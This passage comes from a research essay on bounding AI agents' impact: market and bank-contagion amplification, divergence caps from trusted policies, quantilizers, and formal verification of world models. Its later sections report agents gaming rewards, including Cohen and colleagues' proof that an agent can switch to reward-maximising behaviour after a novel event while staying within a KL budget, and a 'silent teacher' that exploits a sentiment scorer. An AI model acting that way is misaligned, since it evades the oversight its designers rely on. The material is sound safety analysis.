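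*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates that investing 1 dollar in the stock market as a whole raises its total value by about 5 dollars. The paper attributes this to rules that many funds follow. Suppose one fund owns every share and must keep 80 per cent of its assets in shares. Its shares are worth 80 dollars, and it has another 20 dollars in bonds. A saver gives it 1.25 dollars, so it tries to buy 1 dollar of shares. Nobody else has any to sell, so the fund still has 21.25 dollars in bonds and cash. Its attempts to buy push up the share price until its shares are worth four times that amount, or 85 dollars, which is 5 dollars more than before.

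Many economists find this hard to accept. In standard models, investors sell as soon as prices rise above what shares are worth, and Bouchaud puts the effect in such models at about 1 cent per dollar. Marginal Revolution's *This piece is proving to have legs* (2021) raises the concern that, under the hypothesis, people could earn excess returns by watching what others buy. In Bouchaud's theory, anyone who buys and then sells loses money on average, which answers part of this objection. He also argues that professional traders compete to remove any price pattern that others could exploit.

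Later estimates have not settled the size of the effect. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) gives Gabaix and Koijen's own estimates as 3 to 8 dollars, depending on the statistical model. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) applied a different method to the same kind of data and found that a 1 per cent rise in prices reduces demand for shares by only 0.05 per cent, which, taken literally, implies an effect of 20 dollars per dollar. According to *Granular Instrumental Variables* (2026), the size of the effect "remains controversial", and two other studies found effects of about 1.2 and 0.3 to 0.5 for single stocks.

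If an agent is allowed to spend 1 million dollars on shares, its average effect on total value could be anywhere from 10,000 to 20 million dollars, based on these market-wide figures. The operator therefore knows the gain only to within a factor of 2,000, even though the cap is known exactly.

### When one trade sets off others

Traders also react to each other, so a single order may start a chain of further orders. Researchers describe such chains with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes more events likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate of events at time t is

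λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news. The sum covers all past events, and φ(t − tᵢ) is the amount that an event at time tᵢ still adds to the rate. The total area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. Those events trigger others in turn, so n acts as a loop gain. By the small-gain formula, one outside event leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) events in total, counting itself. That is 10 events if n is 0.9 and 100 if n is 0.99, and there is no limit if n is 1 or more.

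In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette proposed n as a measure of how far markets react to themselves. They studied price changes in a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) summarises their estimate as near 0.9. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud estimated that n was close to 1 for the same contract.

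Hardiman and colleagues argue that the lower estimate came from assuming that each event's influence fades quickly. If influence lasts for hours or days, a model with a short memory counts late reactions as new outside events, so its estimate of n is too low. They tested this on simulated data in which n was exactly 1 and the fastest reactions changed over the years as they had in the real market. Fitting a short-memory model to half-hour windows gave estimates of n that were below 1 and rose steadily, as Filimonov and Sornette had reported for the real market.

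Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that estimates of n can also be too high. If news arrives ten times as often in the morning as at midday, a model that assumes a constant rate of news will attribute the extra morning events to events triggering each other. Longer windows include more of these changes in the rate of news, so using them to avoid underestimating n makes overestimating it more likely.

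Both objections may be right, so the gain could be 10, 100 or unlimited.

Even an exact value of n would give only an average. In a Hawkes process with n = 0.9, about 41 per cent of outside events trigger nothing, but nearly 2 per cent lead to 100 events or more. Larger chains are rarer but can be any size, so the worst-case response has no limit even though n is below 1. The branching ratio also counts price changes regardless of direction, and a hundred changes that cancel out may do little harm. Finally, the researchers in this dispute inferred triggering from the timing of events. None of them added events at random and counted what followed, as the experimenters did with votes and donations.

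### A proved limit on losses between banks

Debts between banks follow stricter rules than trading does, which makes it possible to prove a bound. In Eisenberg and Noe's 2001 model, each bank owes money to other banks and to outsiders, such as depositors, and owns outside assets, such as mortgages. After a shock reduces the value of those assets, a bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, and each creditor gets the same fraction of its claim.

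What each bank can pay depends on what it receives from the others, so we need a set of payments that are consistent with each other. We first assume that every bank pays in full and calculate what each could then afford to pay. We then repeat the calculation using those amounts. The payments never rise from one round to the next, so they settle at a consistent solution. There is exactly one solution if every bank owes money to outsiders, either directly or through a chain of debts between banks.

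*How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) gives an example with a central bank and four small ones. The central bank has 150 in outside assets and owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each small bank, so its net worth is 10. Each small bank has 50 in outside assets plus the 10 the central bank owes it, and it owes 55 to outsiders, so its net worth is 5.

| Loss of the central bank's outside assets | Central bank pays, out of 140 | Each small bank receives, out of 10 | Outcome |
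|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 10 | Every bank pays in full |
| 80 | 70 | 5 | The central bank defaults; the small banks can just pay |
| 94 | 56 | 4 | Every bank defaults; each small bank is 1 short |

The total shortfall has a limit that depends on β⁺, the largest fraction of its debts that any bank in the system owes to other banks. When a bank is 1 dollar short, other banks lose at most β⁺ of that dollar and outsiders lose the rest. Those banks can then pass on at most (β⁺)² of it to other banks, and so on. The shortfalls therefore total at most 1/(1 − β⁺) times the original one. In the example, β⁺ is 40/140, so the factor is 1.4. In the last row of the table, the central bank is 84 short and the small banks are 4 short in total, for a total of 88, well below the limit of 84 × 1.4 = 118.

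This is the same formula as for the Hawkes process, but β⁺ comes from balance sheets instead of a disputed statistical fit. β⁺ is below 1 whenever every bank owes something to outsiders, and the formula doesn't require knowing which bank owes money to which.

Glasserman and Young estimated β⁺ at 0.43 from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test, so the factor is about 1.75. The published data didn't show how much banks owed each other, so Glasserman and Young assumed that each bank owed other banks as much as those banks owed it. If the estimate of β⁺ is right, each dollar of destroyed outside assets can cause at most 1.75 dollars of missed payments, for a total of 2.75 dollars. This is a gain bound, and it holds for every shock and every pattern of debts in the model.

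The average effect is much smaller, because a bank's net worth absorbs most shocks before the bank misses any payment. Suppose each bank has at most a 1 per cent chance of a direct loss that wipes out its net worth. Glasserman and Young prove that debts between banks then raise expected losses by at most 1.75 per cent (0.01 × 1.75), compared with a system without those debts. This result, unlike the gain bound, assumes that losses scale with a bank's assets and that extreme losses are not too common.

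They also show that no loss of one bank's outside assets can make a whole group of other banks default if the group's combined net worth exceeds the first bank's debts to other banks. In the example, the central bank owes other banks 40 and the four small banks have a combined net worth of 20, so the central bank can bring down all four.

An operator could not yet apply this bound to an agent's spending, because the bound starts from the value of the assets destroyed. If an agent can destroy 1,000 dollars of a bank's assets by spending 1 dollar, the total loss can reach 2,750 dollars. The operator still needs a limit on the value of the assets an agent can destroy with a given amount of spending.

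### Losses outside the model

The proof assumes that a default destroys no value except through unpaid debts. In practice, bankruptcy also brings legal fees and delays. Glasserman and Young represent these by multiplying each shortfall by 1 + γ. With γ = 0.5, a loss of 57 at the central bank is enough to make all the small banks default. The loss leaves the central bank 47 short, bankruptcy costs raise the shortfall to 70.5, and each small bank receives less than half of its claim.

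The loop gain also rises, from β⁺ to (1 + γ) × β⁺. For the European banks this is 1.5 × 0.43 = 0.645, which raises the bound on extra expected losses from 1.75 to 4.2 per cent. (The formula printed in the paper omits a factor of 1 + γ, but the 4.2 per cent includes it.) The bound fails once the loop gain reaches 1, at a γ of about 1.3. Glasserman and Young consider even a γ of 0.5 quite large, so bankruptcy costs alone are unlikely to raise the loop gain that far.

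Forced sales are a more serious problem. A bank that needs cash may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers their price and reduces the value of similar assets at other banks, even banks that neither owe it money nor lend to it. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) describes several extensions of the Eisenberg–Noe model that include such sales. *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (2026) gives a simple version in which initial losses y lead to additional losses MGy, where the matrix G converts banks' losses into falls in asset prices and M records how much of each asset each bank holds.

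If the additional losses force further sales, the process repeats. If each dollar of losses leads to sales that cost the banks another dollar or more, losses grow until the banks have nothing left to sell. The banks' debts to outsiders kept β⁺ below 1, but no accounting rule keeps the loop gain from forced sales below 1. That gain depends on how far prices fall when banks sell, and the measurements of price response are uncertain. Sato and Kanazawa also excluded the kind of day on which banks in a crisis sell.

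We can infer little from calm periods about whether that loop gain is below 1. In the model in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008), contagion can be very unlikely yet extremely widespread when it happens. Gai and Kapadia add that a system's past resilience to large shocks is not a reliable guide to the future. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, argue that a dense network of debts makes banks safer when shocks are small but spreads the damage once shocks exceed a certain size. Someone who tested such a network only with small shocks could wrongly conclude that more connections always help.

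Fear of default can also cause losses before any bank misses a payment. If investors doubt that a bank will pay, its debts lose market value, and other banks that hold those debts must record a loss. Investors may then doubt those banks too. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that about two-thirds of the losses linked to borrowers' and trading partners' credit in the 2007–2009 crisis came from such markdowns, and only a third from actual defaults.

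In the basic model, the central bank's net worth protects the small banks from losses of up to 10. With markdowns, a loss of 5 can reduce the value of the small banks' claims. Glasserman and Young conclude that a loss of confidence alone can lower values throughout the system. An agent might cause such a loss of confidence with a single false message about a bank, without destroying any of the outside assets whose loss is the starting point for the bound of 2.75 dollars per dollar.

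## Are there caps that bound impact in any environment?

Sending a false message about a bank uses almost none of an agent's budget, and nobody can say in advance how much damage the message would do. But the operator may know how rarely a trusted employee in the same job would send one. If the agent must behave almost exactly as that employee would, it will almost never send one either, and the operator doesn't need to know how the market would react.

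A cap of this kind limits how far the agent departs from a trusted policy. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the cap limits the distance between two probability distributions. This bounds the change in the probability of any event, however strongly the environment amplifies the agent's actions.

### Why no environment can amplify the departure

Suppose an agent takes over from the managers of a pension fund. Faced with a certain set of prices, the managers buy with probability 0.50, hold with probability 0.30 and sell with probability 0.20. The agent's probabilities are 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. Buying has become 0.05 more likely, and the other two actions together 0.05 less likely. The total variation distance between the two policies is therefore 0.05. In general, if the agent takes action a with probability p(a) and the trusted policy takes it with probability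 q(a), the distance is

δ = ½ × Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The sum counts every increase and every decrease, and these are equal in total, so half of it gives the increases alone.

Now choose any event, such as a market crash within a year, and let h(a) be the probability that it happens if the fund takes action a. Replacing the managers with the agent changes the probability of a crash by

Σ (p(a) − q(a)) × h(a)

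Because h(a) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. The sum reaches its maximum, δ, when h is 1 for every action that became more likely and 0 for all the others. It reaches its minimum, −δ, when these values are reversed. The probability of a crash, or of any other event, therefore changes by at most δ.

The environment enters this proof only through h. In a strongly amplifying environment, h may jump from 0 to 1 between two almost identical actions, but it can't go above 1. If we measure the input by the distance between policies and the impact by the distance between the resulting distributions of events, every environment has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. We can make almost any gain look small by choosing suitable measures, but with these measures the operator can calculate the input without the world model that the Guaranteed Safe AI framework requires.

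The guarantee limits the probability of a disaster but not its size. If harm can range from 0 to 100 billion dollars, a δ of 0.01 can still add 1 billion dollars to the expected harm.

When an agent acts repeatedly, the allowed differences between its policy and the managers' policy add up. We can model the agent and the managers as choosing each action with the same random draw, arranged so that their choices match as often as possible. If their policies differ by at most δ in every situation, the choices differ with probability at most δ at each step. Both face the same situation until their choices first differ, so the probability that they ever differ is at most the sum of the δs. Over a thousand actions with δ = 0.001, that sum is 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Keeping the sum to 0.01 over the same thousand actions would require an average δ of 0.00001.

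### Limiting ratios instead of differences

Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data, uses a similar guarantee. It requires that including or leaving out one person's record change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, for some chosen ε. Nothing that anyone later does with the output alone can weaken this protection. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so if an insurer using the output would refuse someone with probability 2 per cent when their record is left out, the probability is at most 2.21 per cent when it is included.

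If p(a) is at most c × q(a) for every action a, we can multiply both sides by h(a) and sum over all actions. No event is therefore more than c times as likely under p as under q.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied a ratio limit to AI agents. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her proposal, the quantilizer, as an alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, each action in the top hundredth becomes 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, and the rest are never chosen. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The expected harm from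 using a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio over the agent's own actions:

KL = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

No environment can increase the KL divergence either. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance δ is at most √(KL/2), with KL measured in nats, so a cap of 0.02 nats keeps δ at or below 0.1.

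To compare the three caps, suppose that one in a million of the managers' trading plans would crash the market.

| Cap on the agent | Highest possible probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL of at most 0.02 nats | About 1 in 350 |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.01 | About 1 in 100 |

For the KL cap, the table uses the exact limit for an event this rare. Pinsker's inequality alone would give only 1 in 10.

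The quantilizer has the lowest figure even though it departs furthest from the managers. Its total variation distance from them can be 0.99 and its KL divergence 4.6 nats. A KL cap of 4.6 nats would by itself allow a 38 per cent chance of a crash. The quantilizer does better because it limits the probability ratio for every action, whereas a KL cap limits only an average.

For common harms, a total variation cap can give a stronger guarantee than a quantilizer. If 2 per cent of the managers' plans lose money, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only losing plans, but a total variation cap of 0.01 keeps the chance of choosing one at or below 3 per cent.

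An agent that seeks the highest reward would go as far as these limits allow. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under a total variation cap, such an agent raises the probability of only those actions with the highest expected reward. If the crash looked like the most profitable plan, an agent with δ = 0.01 would follow the managers 99 per cent of the time and choose the crash the other 1 per cent. It could do so even if the managers never would. A ratio limit or a finite KL limit excludes anything the trusted policy never does.

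### What the guarantee costs

The trusted policy has to act. Resource caps usually take doing nothing as the baseline, but an agent within 0.01 of that baseline would do nothing 99 per cent of the time, and a quantilizer based on it would never act.

The trusted policy must also be safe in the environment where the agent will work. Showing from the record alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most one plan in a million causes a crash would require about 3 million plans without a crash. The market may also have changed since the managers made those trades. The operator no longer has to know how the world responds to every possible input, but still needs evidence of how it responds to the usual ones.

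Even a low crash probability per plan matters if the agent works fast. At 1 in 10,000, an agent that carries out 10,000 plans a year could cause an average of one crash a year.

Repeated choices weaken a ratio limit faster than a difference limit, because the ratios multiply. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can make an event at most twice as likely with one decision, but up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely with 20. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The operator could apply the limit once, to a complete plan, but then the agent must choose among whole plans that people might have made. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to calculate the policy, under a cost independence assumption. This assumption about how costs combine is again a claim about the environment, as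 the vault with two keys illustrates.

The same inequality that limits disasters also limits useful discoveries, because it applies to every event, good or bad. If only one in a billion of the plans that medical researchers might propose would lead to a cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance of finding one. With a total variation cap of 0.01, the probability of any success can rise by at most 1 percentage point. An operator who wants the agent to do something people almost never do must therefore permit a large departure from human behavior.

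Within these limits, MIRI notes that quantilizing is the best strategy for the bound it guarantees on cost. Quantilizing also answers the objection that an agent that settles for a good enough result might build a second agent that maximises without restraint. If people would rarely build such an agent, a quantilizer builds one at most 1/q times as often as they would.

#### Hidden benefits can offset hidden costs

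The bound on expected cost assumes that costs are never negative. Suppose that half of the managers' plans benefit the public by a million dollars, the other half cost the public a million, and the agent's utility function ignores these side effects. On average the managers do no harm. But if the harmful plans are more profitable, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from those, and its expected cost is a million dollars. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee. If the harm has a known limit but the benefit has none, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

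Carey also tested quantilizers in three games, using recordings of people playing. In each game, the agent's stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. For example, a simulated one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, while the designer wanted it to stay up and travel far. Agents trained only on the stated reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the designer's measure. But the quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation only in the robot game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

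These quantilizers were neural networks trained on samples of human play. They only approximated the policy in the theorem, so the 1/q bound did not strictly apply to them.

### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Developers first train a base model to predict text that people wrote, then use reinforcement learning to make it more useful, with a penalty or limit on its KL divergence from the base model. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained this way. The trusted policy here is people, and the base model only imitates them.

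Staying close to an imitation does not guarantee staying close to the original. Suppose a careful technician never deletes a database, but a model of the technician does so 1 per cent of the time. The technician's KL divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the technician, because the agent sometimes deletes a database and the technician never does.

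Total variation distance avoids this problem. If the model is within 0.01 of the technician and the agent is within 0.01 of the model, the agent is within 0.02 of the technician. But relying on this bound requires knowing that the model is that close to the technician in the situation the agent now faces, and training gives good evidence only about familiar situations.

#### Waiting for something new to happen

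Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be exploited. They consider an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of the human, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that describes the human well. Add an instruction to switch to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward as soon as some event E occurs.
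2. If this addition takes 20 bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.
3. As long as E has never happened, both programs make the same predictions. No amount of data about the human can change their relative weights.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the switch a probability of about one in a million.
5. An agent that switches with certainty has a total KL divergence of at most ln(2²⁰), about 14 nats, however long it goes on acting afterwards.

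The addition is short if E is easy to describe and the goal is simple, such as adding up rewards. More training data helps only by using up events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

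The theorem is a strong objection to generous limits, but a strict limit still works against this particular switch. With a lifetime cap of 0.02 nats, the probability that the agent makes the switch is at most about 1 in 350, by the same calculation as for the market crash. But those 0.02 nats have to cover every word the agent ever writes.

#### The silent teacher

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Mixtral, a language model then near the state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student simulated by Mixtral. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and higher scores earned the agent more reward. A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, because the agent ignored it after finding a good enough strategy. The researchers therefore built a network that could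 not exceed a total KL budget, set at 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

The agents learned to stay silent, because the student tended to be silent when the teacher was, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. They used most of their KL budget to establish this pattern in the first few replies, and staying silent after that used little more of it. The 10-nat agent managed this only partly. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

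A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to do with certainty something that the base model does once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who answers a student with repeated silence. If so, the agent's behaviour was further from people's than from the base model's, but this rests on their judgement about real conversations, not a measurement. The experiment supports the worry that an agent with a small budget can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test the claim that the highest-reward policies are simple, because silence would have been a simple pattern whatever reward it earned.

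When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. A limit that looks small per token can therefore permit a complete change of behaviour.

#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different baseline, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible description of the human assigns to it, instead of the average over all of them. If one plausible description assigns a 1 per cent probability to the technician deleting the database and another assigns zero, the baseline uses zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person what to do.

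If the true description is among the plausible ones, this baseline never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Capping a policy's KL divergence from the baseline then also caps its divergence from the human at the same value. An earlier theorem shows that the requests for help become rare over time. But the method takes too much computation to run exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. It also relies on people being available to answer.

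### Limiting capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use the same kind of limit for another purpose. They ask what happens if an agent pursues an imperfect goal with great skill, and whether limiting it would help.

In their model, a designer values each possible outcome between −1 and 1 but can give the agent only a proxy, an imperfect version of those values. The agent knows exactly how the environment responds and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare its performance with two reference points:

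| Reference point | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Contemporary value, V₀ | The best average result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's values |
| Primordial value, V₁ | The best average result from skilfully pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's values |

A performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which is at least v and at most V₀. Here v is V₁ plus half the standard deviation of the results at that point.

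Their first theorem gives the least amount of information about the designer's values that a safe proxy must contain, in bits:

(1/p) × [ V × log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)) ]

An agent that knows its environment can bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Here p is the average of that maximum over possible environments, for the outcome where the average is highest. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If p is also at most one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes.

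The size of this figure depends on assuming that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's values don't fit this assumption, since a single sentence such as "nobody in the city may die" rules out an enormous number of outcomes. A second theorem allows the designer to value groups of similar outcomes together, and Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny. But if even one group were so broad that a capable agent could nearly always reach it, p would be close to 1, and the factor 1/p would make almost no difference.

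#### Less skill, better results

Their third theorem limits the agent's capability. The agent now chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P, P₀)

where P₀ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and λ is the strength of optimisation. At λ = 0 the agent simply follows P₀. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the proxy may contain, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the average result is better than V₀. Since the threshold for catastrophe is at or below V₀, the result is not catastrophic.

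The proof uses a proxy that combines a weak signal of the designer's values with random noise. Raising λ slightly above 0 shifts probability towards policies that score higher on the proxy, which are slightly better on average. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find a suitable λ. It also doesn't cover every proxy. If a proxy's errors systematically favour harmful outcomes, even slight optimisation could be worse than none. The result holds only on average, so it doesn't rule out a small probability of disaster.

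#### Is uninformed behaviour safe?

Because the threshold is never above V₀, the best uninformed policy is by definition not catastrophic. The substantive assumption is that V₀ is well above V₁, meaning that an agent acting in ignorance does far better than one skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which would fall over and lie there. They also describe a coding agent at an electricity company that, if it acted at random, would be unlikely to produce even a software change that the company's staff would accept.

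This assumption is a claim about environmental sensitivity, though a much weaker one than a Lipschitz condition. It requires that unskilled inputs usually do little, but allows a few well-chosen inputs to do almost anything. A gate with a 64-bit lock fits the assumption because random messages leave it shut. If the gate had a single unlabelled switch, random behaviour would open it about half the time. The electricity company is closer to the locked gate because people review each change before it takes effect. Its safety against random behaviour therefore comes partly from safeguards that someone built and has to maintain.

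Marklund and colleagues measure V₀ by the best uninformed policy. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, because doing nothing may be safe even where random behaviour is not. But if doing nothing is the only best uninformed policy, P₀ consists of it alone, and any other behaviour has an infinite KL divergence from it. The agent then does nothing, whatever the value of λ. The third theorem also no longer applies, because it requires at least two best uninformed policies that sometimes differ in their results. To get useful work from a limited agent, the designer therefore needs an environment in which several kinds of uninformed action are as safe as inaction.

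## Could an amplification bound be defended or monitored in an open world?

An operator who relies on an amplification bound has to state a claim about the environment, prove what follows from it, and give others good reason to believe the claim. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a general framework for doing this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that AI systems in safety-critical roles need quantitative guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that testing alone can't supply them.

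### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect.

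The greenhouse's world model might put the rise in noon temperature at 0.3 to 0.5 degrees per kWh, and the specification might allow the agent to warm the air by at most 5 degrees. With a cap of 10 kWh, the verifier only has to check that 10 × 0.5 is no more than 5.

Formally, the world model takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Probabilities can describe the clouds, and the set covers things nobody can assign odds to, such as whether the gardener opens a window. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set, so the modeller can list the gardener's possible actions without predicting which one will occur.

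But the set covers only what the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the gas boiler, the verifier will certify the 5-degree limit even though a single signal can break it. The modeller can't solve this by allowing for anything at all, because then the verifier can't certify any useful limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 90 per cent over 1,000 steps and 37 per cent over 10,000. Like the error limit for a learned model, ε has to hold in whatever states the agent brings about, not only in ordinary operation.

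The framework ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4 someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The limit on an agent's departure from a trusted policy is a level 5 guarantee, but an amplification bound can't be, because for any bound K there is a possible world with a higher gain.

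### Where an amplification bound would enter

Two numbers would be enough to put an amplification bound into a world model. Suppose that spending c units of the resource in one step adds at most K × c to the gap between the actual course and the baseline, and that any existing gap grows by at most a factor G per step. If G is at least 1, an agent with a budget of B can cause an impact after n steps of at most

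K × B × Gⁿ⁻¹

With K = 0.5 and B = 10, the limit is 5 degrees if G is 1, but about 45 degrees after 24 steps if G is 1.1. The verifier can check both conditions one step at a time, without examining whole histories.

The set of possibilities complicates the comparison with the baseline. Suppose that opening the window lowers the temperature by 3 degrees. If the gardener may open it in one course of events and leave it shut in the other, the two can end up 3 degrees apart even when the agent does nothing, so no cap can bring the bound below 3 degrees. The verifier could assume that the gardener does the same thing in both, but this would ignore any influence the agent has on the gardener, for example through a message asking for the window to stay shut. The modeller could instead limit how much the gardener's behaviour changes in response to the agent. This limit is a sensitivity like the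 one in performative prediction, and published estimates of such sensitivities are hard to find.

### Can anyone verify the world model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs establish facts about symbols, not about the physical world. Engineers formally verified that bugs would not cause the Perseverance lander's software to fail during the 2021 Mars landing. Their proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

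Defenders of the framework reply that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 12 or 49. An amplification bound is also an upper limit, so it requires a less precise world model than a forecast does. But a limit loose enough to cover every input the cap allows may not rule anything out.

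Dickson also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a whole body for years. Defenders answer that a narrower check would be enough. If none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, it can't infect anyone, so the model only has to cover how those proteins interact with the proteins on the cell's surface. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

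An operator could apply the same idea to an agent. Some large effects have to pass through a particular device, such as a boiler switch or the gates of a dam. If the operator can show that the agent's messages never reach that device, they don't need to model what lies beyond it. But the agent then can't use the device for harmless purposes either. The check on viruses works because every infection involves entering a cell, and nobody has a similar list of steps that every harmful message must go through.

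A third dispute is over how much data about the starting state a bound requires. Dickson notes that scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to record about a millionth of a human brain. Defenders reply that only precise predictions require such data. This reply works for a contracting world, where the amplification bound is the same from every starting state, but it fails for the crowd in Granovetter's model, where the effect of one artificial signature depends on a single person's threshold. If that threshold is unknown, a sound bound has to cover the case in which everyone signs.

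A commenter on Dickson's essay raises the objection closest to amplification. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. The commenter asks how anyone could prove that it never sends a series of innocuous requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would need to account for every system the program might reach.

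Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, argues in the same discussion that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. His aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. For amplification bounds, engineers would prove that a server responds acceptably to every message, whoever sends it, instead of proving that one agent's messages are harmless. If every system within the agent's reach had a proven gain, the operator could combine the gains as in a chain or a loop. But the gain of any unverified server would be unknown, and Omohundro expects a difficult period in which older systems remain vulnerable.

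In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly. A resource cap similarly moves the problem from whether the agent will behave well to whether ω(B) is small.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is true, but the assumptions behind an amplification bound need far more evidence than those behind a limit on how far an agent may depart from a trusted policy.

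They also argue that if an AI can be powerful enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument doesn't carry over to amplification bounds, because an agent needs an accurate model of only one way to cause a large effect, while the bound has to cover every way. An agent can also cause a large effect by accident, without any model.

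Even a correct proof may describe the wrong system. Dickson asks how anyone could know that a real machine matches the one in the proof. Defenders propose cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could show that the meter enforcing a cap is genuine. But nobody built the internet or a stock market to a single design, and both keep changing after the proof is finished.

Dickson agrees that AI will probably help find proofs, but doubts that it will help soon enough with building models and collecting data. Defenders expect AI assistants to speed up modelling too. For amplification bounds, the harder part is discovering what the environment contains. An AI could search for strong amplifiers, but by the spike argument, failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

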